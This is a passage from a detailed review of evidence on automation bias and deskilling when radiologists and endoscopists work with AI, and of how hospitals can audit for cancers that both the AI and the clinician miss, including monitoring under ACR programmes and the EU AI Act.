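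The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

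| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

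The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. They were therefore already running a schedule of AI-free days, and 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period were unaided. The Decoder reported that experts responded to the study by calling for regular practice without AI, but these doctors were getting a great deal of it. If AI caused the fall, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. (The fall might have been larger with AI every day, which the study could not test.)

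There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. The total workload may have risen by less than this, because the doctors had stopped doing the programme's screening colonoscopies, but the mix of patients may have changed.

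Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also suspects that some differences between the patients remained. She notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors inspected the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects detection.

The results of the AI-aided colonoscopies strengthen these doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the aided rate should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%, no better than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Detection would fall both with and without AI if the patients or workload changed, or if the doctors became less careful in general. A loss of unaided skill alone should have lowered detection less when the AI was marking growths.

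Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. The analysis includes only about 39 aided colonoscopies per doctor, although the doctors did others that it excluded. Osmani suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. That would still put patients at risk when doctors work without AI, but changing a habit back should be easier than relearning a skill.

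### After the AI is gone

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate habit from skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one growth of 5 mm or larger.

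| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so their true detection rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher after removal largely because three doctors with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. In a model that allowed for differences between doctors, their odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

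Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped altogether. They suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is removed. If so, isolated AI-free days may be a poor remedy, because doctors would still have the habits they formed while working with AI. A longer break might work better, but the benefit could disappear when the AI returned.

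Two other colonoscopy studies found no sign of lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues. It found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though three years of ordinary learning could have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later did better when working independently, but the study covered only six doctors.

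Radiology has no equivalent evidence. Sánchez's review covered literature up to August 2026, and its findings on lost skill rest on the Polish study alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review for sonographers, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession either. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of the AI's positive results over time. That measures growing reliance on the software, but nobody tested how well they read without it.

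Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which detection fell when participants expected AI support. This supports the idea that people take less care when they expect help, which can happen on the first day of using AI, without any loss of skill.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Evidence for the other two premises comes mainly from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers use a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel while an automated system handled the engine gauges, and they also had to watch for its failures.

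In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A control group left it automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed. This directly supports premises 2 and 3, since the manual work improved performance on automated work. Manual control took about 11% of the 90 minutes, similar to the 10% schedule in the example above.

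But the experiment followed the volunteers for only about another 40 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. It also provides little evidence about skill, because people don't forget how to read a gauge in under an hour. The volunteers had stopped paying enough attention to the engine, and doing the task themselves brought their attention back.

Periods of manual control have not always improved later monitoring of automation. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, 54 students completed four 25-minute sessions, and half of them repeatedly took back manual control. They detected more malfunctions while in manual control, but the study found no "adaptive recovery", which suggests that the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. With only nine people in each condition, the study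 could have missed a modest benefit. If this result applied to radiology, unaided sessions would protect against automation bias only for the patients whose images were read in those sessions.

### Learning that the aid can miss

Besides working without the automation, people may need to see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault.

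The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the others. The researchers told this second group after each practice session how well they had detected faults. All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced misses |
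|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

A warning alone helped students little, but experiencing a miss helped them a great deal. The gap between the groups had nearly disappeared by the second missed fault, when the students who had only been warned had also experienced a miss. Those trained on misses also checked the system more often while the aid was silent (19 checks a minute, compared with 14).

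The protection was specific to the type of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse pattern. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more while the aid gave no alert. Practice with false alarms would therefore not be enough to prevent omission errors by radiologists, who would also need to see cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

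An unaided session does not give the radiologist experience of the AI's misses, because the radiologist never learns what the AI would have shown. Running the AI afterwards and reporting its misses would give that experience, but only rarely. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, it would miss about one every three years among the 500 examinations read unaided each year. A training set of past AI misses could show a radiologist 20 in an afternoon.

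### From gauges to scans

The results of these experiments apply only partly to radiology. Students who doubted the aid could call up reliable readings that showed whether it was wrong. A radiologist who doubts the AI can only look again at the same ambiguous image. The aid in the spacecraft simulator also missed two of 14 faults in under two hours, while the screening AI in the example misses one cancer in about 1,400 examinations, so any caution a radiologist gains from an unaided session has to last through many cases in which the AI is right.

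The cause of the errors also differs. In the flight simulator, other tasks competed with the engine gauges for attention, so people could miss a failure because they were looking elsewhere. Radiologists already look at every mammogram, and the eye-tracking evidence suggests that AI harms their reading more by changing their judgement than by reducing their search. Manual control could restore attention without correcting the belief that an unmarked shadow is probably harmless. Hilburn, in *Dynamic decision aiding*, also noted that evidence for handing tasks back and forth came mostly from control and monitoring tasks.

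However, reading scans depends much more on a skill that takes years to build, so unaided practice could matter more over a radiologist's career than an experiment lasting an hour or two could detect.

### What 500 unaided examinations can measure

The radiologist in the example sees only 3.5 cancers a year in unaided sessions, too few to measure sensitivity. If there were four and the radiologist found three, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%, so the radiologist could be excellent or very poor. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points either way requires about 62 cancers, which this radiologist would need almost 18 years to accumulate. Some of the missed cancers would also come to light only a year or two after the examination.

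Even a radiologist who read 50% of cases unaided would need three and a half years. Twenty radiologists on the 10% schedule would together see about 70 cancers a year, enough to give a rough average of their performance but not to identify one radiologist whose performance has dropped.

Measuring unaided skill therefore requires test sets enriched with cancer cases. Reading a set of 124 past mammograms, 62 of them with cancer, takes one to two hours at 30 to 60 seconds each. Repeating the test each year with new cases of similar difficulty would reveal large changes in skill, but the 10-point margin of error is too wide to detect small ones.

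Like other enriched sets, the test would probably overstate a radiologist's sensitivity in the clinic. It would also miss automation bias if everyone read the whole set unaided. Detecting that bias would require a set with many cancers that the AI had missed, and radiologists would have to read similar cases with and without the AI's output.

### How much unaided work is enough

No radiology trial appears to have tested how scheduled unaided reading affects missed findings, so nobody knows how much is enough. Evidence from other fields doesn't point to a minimum either. Manual control for 11% of the time helped in the flight simulator, while the Polish doctors' detection fell even though they did almost half their colonoscopies unaided.

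The right schedule probably depends on its purpose. If attention fades within an hour, as in the flight simulator, a monthly AI-free day would be far too infrequent, and ten minutes in each session would make more sense. Skill presumably fades over months or years, so longer but less frequent practice could maintain it. An annual test is enough for measurement. A 10% quota applied as one AI-free day every two weeks might suit none of these purposes.

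A useful trial would randomly assign radiologists to scheduled reading without AI or to continuous AI use, then compare how many cancers they missed when reading with AI. Counting missed cancers in ordinary screening would be impractical. The radiologist in the example meets 35 cancers a year and, at the sensitivity seen in MASAI's AI group, misses about seven. Detecting a reduction of 0.2 missed cancers a year would take thousands of radiologists in each group. A test set with many cancers that the AI missed could detect an effect on automation bias with far fewer radiologists, although it would not prove a benefit in the clinic.

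### Patients who go without AI

One objection to unaided sessions is that patients lose the benefit of AI so that radiologists can practise. In the Polish trial, the researchers considered withholding AI acceptable because colonoscopy with and without it were both routine care. That argument is strongest where the benefit of AI is in doubt. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on AI in colonoscopy, according to Zhou, and experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial got no measurable benefit from it.

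It is weaker in breast screening. At the detection rates in MASAI, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 14 fewer cancers at screening if two radiologists read a tenth of the mammograms without AI. A single unaided radiologist would probably find fewer still. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so the harm to those women's health is uncertain. AI also cut screen-reading workload by 44% in MASAI, and returning a tenth of women to double reading without AI would raise the reduced workload by about 8%.

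Running the AI after the unaided session could catch many of the cancers missed without it. But radiologists who know the AI will check the scans later may search less carefully, as with an unaided first read. Having a colleague handle the alerts would at least keep the original radiologist's verdict separate and on record. The original radiologist would still know a check was coming, though, and someone would have to review the extra false alarms.

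Reading past cases without AI does not affect patients' care, because they have already had their diagnosis. Reading 500 old mammograms instead of 500 current ones would take a radiologist about four to eight hours a year. The set could include far more than 3.5 cancers, and the correct answers would be available immediately. It is therefore hard to justify withholding AI from current patients to preserve or measure radiologists' skill. Restoring vigilance is a better reason for unaided clinical sessions, since a radiologist who searches carefully in a test may not do so in the 200th mammogram of an ordinary day. But this reason holds only if the benefit carries over to aided reading, and the two simulator experiments that tested this had conflicting results.

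## Audits of errors and what they can see

In an audit, someone reviews a set of scans that radiologists have already reported and looks for errors. If the auditors find missed disease quickly, the hospital can correct the report and treat the patient. If they find a pattern in the errors, the department can change the software or how its radiologists read later scans. Both benefits depend on finding the misses, which is hardest for joint misses, where the AI and the radiologist both passed a diseased scan as normal.

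Hospitals and researchers use or propose six main kinds of audit:

| Audit | What the auditors check | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordance review | Cases where the AI and the report differ | AI misses that the radiologist caught, and correct alerts that the radiologist dismissed | Joint misses and shared false alarms |
| Override log | How often radiologists reject the AI's output | Changes in reliance on the AI | Joint misses, and who was right in a disagreement |
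| Blind re-reading | A sample of scans that both passed as normal | Joint misses that a fresh reader can see | Misses outside the sample or too subtle for the second reader |
| Follow-up of interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a normal result | Joint misses that came to light before the next screening | Slow-growing cancers, and the reason for each miss |
| Seeded cases | Reports on known cases placed among ordinary work | How often radiologists miss known disease while using the AI | Misses in real patients |
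| Fixed local dataset | The AI's output on stored scans with known answers | AI misses, and changes after an update | Anything the radiologists do |

### Discordance review and joint misses

Discordance review appeals to hospitals because it saves a lot of work. In *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)*, Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi (2022) used software to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's report and compare it with the AI's result. People checked only the cases where the two differed, which the researchers say can cut human effort by up to several orders of magnitude. They tested this method on 1,936 head CT scans, looking for bleeding inside the skull.

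They also hid a random half of the AI's alerts from the radiologists. Comparing the two halves can show how much the alerts help, but it can't measure omission errors, because when the AI missed a bleed there was no alert to show or hide.

The method saves work by skipping every case on which the AI and the radiologist agree, but automation bias adds missed cancers to that group. As an example, we assume that a programme screens 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer, and that the AI flags 63 of the cancers and misses seven. For simplicity, we also assume that the radiologists report all 63 flagged cancers. In the Taib experiment, readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it.

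| | Radiologists catch 71% of AI misses | Radiologists catch 39% of AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses caught (disagreements) | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Joint misses | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| AI sensitivity if the reports count as the truth | 93% | 96% |

Automation bias has turned about two disagreements into cases that both the radiologist and the AI miss. A discordance review would therefore show fewer AI misses than before, and the department might conclude that the software had improved, although its true sensitivity is 90% in both columns. If the radiologists never caught any of its misses, an audit based on their reports would put its sensitivity at 100%.

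Published studies of AI in hospitals often don't measure how many findings were missed. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* compared the AI's positive results on head CT scans with the final reports, but the researchers did not re-evaluate the 2,018 scans that the AI had called negative. The study therefore shows how many alerts were right, but not how many bleeds were missed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared the four months before a hospital introduced AI with the four months after, and identified clots by searching the radiology reports for words such as "embolus". This method can show whether radiologists reported more clots, but it can't count clots that no report mentioned in either period.

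Discordance review is much better at finding the opposite error, where the AI flagged the disease but the radiologist read the exam as normal. The safety net in the German PRAIM study was in effect a discordance review during the reading session.

### What override logs record

An override log takes even less work, since the software can automatically record whether the radiologist accepted its output. Pesapane advises trainees to write one line every time they overrule the model or change their own reading because of it. After a year, they will have a record of where the tool fails on their own patients, though it will cover only the failures that someone noticed.

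The overall rate at which users disagree with an AI is difficult to interpret, and so is a change in that rate over time. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 responses from 33 users of a program in Moscow, who disagreed with it in 20.8% of them. The program may have been wrong that often, or the users may have been. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive results by the second year. The radiologists could have learned that its alerts were usually right, or they could have started checking them less carefully, and rejections would fall in either case.

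Omission errors are hard to detect in such a log. In the example, the AI misses one cancer in about 1,400 examinations, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year sees about 3.5 of these missed cancers. They would catch about 2.5 if they read as well as they do alone, and about 1.4 with automation bias. Nobody could detect a difference of about one cancer a year among all the harmless spots that the radiologist also reports without a prompt from the AI.

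Logs that depend on radiologists pressing a button can also be incomplete and skewed towards errors. Several of the radiologists interviewed by Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* pointed out that some people click and others don't, and that they tend to click on errors more than on normal cases. One called the agree/disagree button "alert reporting" rather than monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight with a worked example from radiology, lists incomplete logging among the ways oversight can fail, along with totals that hide clinically important errors.

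### Re-reading scans that both passed as normal

The direct way to look for abnormalities that both the AI and the first radiologist missed is to have another radiologist read scans that both passed, without knowing the earlier result. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, in which radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays the software had cleared.

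Re-reading a random sample of agreed normals would catch few joint misses because there are so many scans. If the AI leaves 90% of healthy women unflagged and the radiologists call nearly all of those normal, the 10,000 examinations include about 8,900 agreed normals. Re-reading a random 5% means 445 mammograms, or roughly four to seven hours of work at 30 to 60 seconds each. On average, the sample would contain about 0.2 of the 4.3 joint misses. Auditors would have to re-read about 2,100 mammograms to expect one, and they might still overlook it, since a radiologist has already missed it and cancer is even rarer among these mammograms than in ordinary screening.

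An audit that finds no missed cancers would also be weak evidence against automation bias, because that is the usual result whether or not radiologists have it. Even with a perfect second reader, the 5% sample would contain no cancer about 81% of the time if there were 4.3 joint misses, and about 90% of the time if there were 2.0.

Auditors can improve their odds of finding joint misses by using AI scores to choose scans. In the Norwegian screening data described earlier, the top-scoring tenth of examinations contained 93% of the cancers found at screening, the next fifth about 5%, and the remaining 70% only 1.8%. If joint misses follow the same pattern, about three quarters of them lie in that next fifth, just below the AI's threshold. Taking the 445 mammograms from there would raise the expected number of joint misses from 0.2 to about 0.7. However, auditors would never review confident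 misses, because the AI gave those its lowest scores.

A second AI program can also do the sorting, because any cancer that it flags and the first program missed becomes a disagreement again. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives an idea of the yield. Two radiologists and three programs assessed 3,902 head CT scans for bleeding. All five passed 3,517 scans as normal. Experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one program had detected. Nobody checked the 3,517, so any scan with a bleed that all five missed is still counted as normal. But programs from different makers tend to do poorly on the same cases, which limits how much a second one can add.

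### Waiting for interval cancers

Follow-up can find missed cancers without anyone sampling cases for review. If a woman develops symptoms a year after a normal result, her cancer is diagnosed whether or not the AI and the radiologist agreed. These interval cancers are therefore the best routine evidence of cancers that both missed. Researchers also learned from follow-up that the older mammography software did not deliver what hospitals expected, but only after it had been in wide use for years. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009 in which sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

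A single programme would struggle to detect automation bias this way. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, 10,000 women would have about 15 or 16 interval cancers, and chance alone would raise or lower that number by up to eight from one year to the next. The two or so extra joint misses in the example would be too few to distinguish from that variation, even if all of them were diagnosed before the next screening.

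Reviewing each interval cancer individually reveals more, but hindsight makes it unreliable. A reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared can often find a faint trace of it on the earlier mammogram. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later diagnosis. Even a visible tumour doesn't show that the AI contributed to the miss. To investigate that, the hospital has to know what was on the screen at the time. It could then mix the old mammogram with normal ones and give the set to several radiologists, some with the original AI output and some without. If those without it caught the cancer much more often, automation bias would be a likely explanation for the miss.

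### Testing the AI on stored scans

In an editorial accompanying the Taib experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna argued for auditing the software itself. As Hall reported, she warned that even experienced radiologists used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She thought the most reliable solution was probably for each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate dataset representing its own population.

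The concern about updates is realistic, because two versions of one program in the Norwegian data differed by about six percentage points in the share of screen-detected cancers they gave their top score. In the example, if an update lowered the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, its misses would double to 14. If radiologists still caught 39% of them, joint misses would rise from 4.3 to 8.5, and nothing on the radiologists' screens would indicate the change.

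Running both versions on the same stored scans can reveal a drop like that in an afternoon, because only the cancers with a changed result matter. If the set had 100 cancers and the update missed six that the old version had detected, and detected no new ones, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). A drop of five cancers would be borderline.

Old images can't be used to test the AI after an update to the mammography machine, because they were taken before the update. The hospital would need new images, and confirmed cancers accumulate slowly. A test on stored scans also doesn't measure whether radiologists catch the AI's misses, but it does produce a list of those misses, which a department can use for training or as seeded cases.

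### When the answers share the AI's errors

Every test of this kind depends on where its reference answers came from. Suppose a hospital builds its dataset from last year's 10,000 examinations and treats the radiologists' reports, written with AI, as the truth. The dataset then records the 4.3 joint misses as healthy women. When the hospital retests the AI, each of these misses counts as a correct negative. If a better version of the AI flags these women, the test counts its correct detections as false alarms.

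Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference answers can change a result. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI, in random order and four weeks apart. The AI had been trained on labels from a public repository. The researchers scored the students first against the repository's labels for these X-rays and then against the verdicts of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists.

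The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. The panel considered 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's verdicts rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous X-rays, where the AI moved students towards whatever label the repository had, which counted as an improvement.

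The panel found osteoarthritis on two of the X-rays, but the repository and the AI both labelled them healthy. These two X-rays are like joint misses in an audit. Students agreed with the AI in 51 of the 102 readings of them, and all 51 counted as correct under the repository's labels.

This is evidence that flawed reference labels can hide reliance on a wrong AI, though not that they usually do. The panel also found osteoarthritis on three other X-rays that the repository had labelled healthy. The AI agreed with the panel on those three, so the repository's labels made 101 readings in which students had rightly followed the AI count as over-reliance. The repository's labels were made without AI help, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI's output matched them especially often where the panel disagreed with them. The panel members agreed poorly with one another before they discussed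 the cases, so their verdicts are more a second opinion than a correction. Labels that radiologists write while looking at the AI's output should share its errors more often than the repository's labels did, but this experiment did not measure how much more often.

The practical remedy is to build the dataset from biopsies and follow-up, or from readings by people who have not seen the AI's output.

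### Seeded cases in screening and airport security

With seeded cases, auditors know the correct answer before the radiologist reads the scan. Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's ordinary work, giving each case a fictitious name and record and keeping it out of the hospital's official results. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The researchers suggest that hospitals could make the method a routine part of quality audits, although setting it up was laborious.

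An audit to measure automation bias would have to seed cancers that the department's own AI fails to flag. The software would show its output for a random half of them and hide it for the rest, with a notice to the radiologist that the AI was off. If the true figures were 39% and 71%, as in the Taib experiment, about 34 seeded cancers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Evans and colleagues placed 50 cancers in nine months, so placing about 68 at the same rate would take about a year.

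The main obstacle is the small number of AI misses. A programme with 10,000 examinations a year produces about seven, and its staff know of fewer than three of them straight away. Hospitals that use the same AI software would have to pool their cases.

Such an audit can measure the performance of a department but not of individual radiologists, because each one reads too few seeded cases. In the Evans experiment, each read only about eight. Airports have the same problem on a larger scale. Many use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data over many images before judging a screener, drawing those images from a large library that represents real threats, and accounting for how hard each image is.

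Airports also use the system to improve detection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the fictitious threats make targets less rare and give screeners frequent feedback, which real threats almost never provide. Seeded cancers might similarly reduce misses, as well as let auditors count them.

The best evidence for that comes from a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 extra displays, each followed by the right answer. Some students got the extras in a single batch, half of them with a T, while others got them scattered through the block, all with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did in a block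 without extras. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and the students took longer to decide that a display had no T (2.99 seconds against 2.76).

In later experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the extra displays. Eye tracking indicated that the extra displays drew attention to shapes resembling the frequent target, without making people inspect more of the display. The benefit came from targets seeming more common, and feedback alone did not explain it. Seeding obvious tumours would therefore do little to help radiologists find the subtle ones that an AI overlooks.

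A larger problem is the number of seeded cases needed. The scattered extras raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 35 of them with cancer, would need about 1,600 seeded cancers to reach 25%, and more than 500 to reach even 10%. Evans and colleagues raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the seeded cancers. The radiologists learned that a case was seeded only when they tried to file an abnormal report, so nobody who missed one found out. Seeding at a rate that a clinic can tolerate should work as a measurement but is probably too weak as a remedy. A short batch before or during a session would be more practical than scattering hundreds of cases through the year.

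More seeds could also cause more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when the researchers inserted fake ones. In the second experiment, though, their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, because they had become readier to say yes but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The researchers judged this increase too large for screening. None of these experiments gave participants an AI, so it's unknown whether seeding would make radiologists warier of a missing AI mark in particular.

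### Correcting a report and changing later reading

Audits have succeeded most clearly at catching findings that were missed in individual patients. *Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* cites a check of 11,913 CT examinations done for reasons other than looking for blood clots in the lungs. An AI found 49 such clots that radiologists had missed, about one in every 240 examinations. The number found depends on the department, and in the paper's own sample of cancer patients the radiologists had missed none.

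More alerts also mean more doubtful ones. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, expert readers found 71 possible aneurysms on routine brain MRI scans, 67 of which were missing from the original reports. An AI flagged 63 of those 67. The experts rated 14 of the 63 as certain, 15 as likely and 34 as unlikely, and most were only 2 to 4 mm across. Correcting the reports to include the 34 unlikely findings, more than half of those the AI recovered, might have brought patients only worry and another scan.

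These checks compared an AI's findings with reports written without visible input from it. Once radiologists read with an AI, rerunning the same version on the same scans can recover alerts they dismissed, but it repeats the AI's own misses. Finding what both missed takes a different program or another person. A hospital that checks each day's scans overnight can still call a patient back to treat a clot, but when a miss is discovered only through an interval cancer, correcting the old report doesn't help that patient.

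There is much less evidence that audits change how radiologists read afterwards. Results from the spacecraft simulator suggest that experiencing an aid's misses can help, but no trial appears to have tested whether showing radiologists the cancers their AI left unmarked reduces later misses. Counting the errors an audit corrects would not answer this question, because a department could correct more reports every year without any change in how its radiologists read.

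### What hospitals do now

Most departments are not yet close to running all six audits. Between April and June 2024, Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, chosen for their experience of AI or interest in it. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects had not got beyond early testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiology reports by hand. This is a discordance review and has the same blind spot. One participant used software to extract diagnoses from the reports.

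The main obstacle was time. One radiologist had done the work voluntarily and unpaid. Another had received no monitoring suggestions from the software's supplier, and wanted someone to define "AI adverse event" so that hospitals would know what to report. The interviews predate much of the recent growth in AI use, and 16 enthusiasts can't represent the profession. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

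*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that manufacturers had a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Even large centres are still learning how to monitor AI. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports finding few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring.

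The American College of Radiology (ACR) is trying to make monitoring routine. It launched a national registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024, according to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*. ACR (2026) explains how it works:

1. The hospital sends the AI's results and its radiology reports to the registry, without patients' names.
2. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report.
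3. The registry measures how often the two agree and compares the hospital with others that use AI for the same task.
4. The hospital investigates the disagreements locally.

Comparing sites nationally could reveal an AI program that performs unusually badly at one of them, for instance after a change of scanner. But the registry measures agreement between radiologists and the AI, which automation bias increases, so a hospital whose radiologists had stopped questioning the AI would score well. The registry's published list of tasks includes breast density but not breast cancer detection. Uptake was small at first, and only four health systems were fully live when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

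The college approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The parameter recommends that departments test software locally before using it, keep a list of the versions in use, monitor performance for drift and decide in advance when they would switch a program off. The local testing is similar to what Clauser recommends.

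### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some monitoring will become a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the AI Act requires of organisations that use high-risk AI, which would include hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

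Most imaging AI counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, under a regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which might include some state-run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules could change again, because the European Commission has proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly under the medical device rules and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

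A hospital could meet these duties and still learn little about the cancers that both the radiologist and the AI miss. The article requires monitoring but does not mention re-reading scans that both called normal or following up interval cancers, and a hospital can't report an incident that nobody has noticed. The law requires hospitals to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is too short for screening, because an interval cancer may appear a year or two after the mammogram. If the hospital has deleted its logs by then, it can no longer establish what the AI showed the radiologist.
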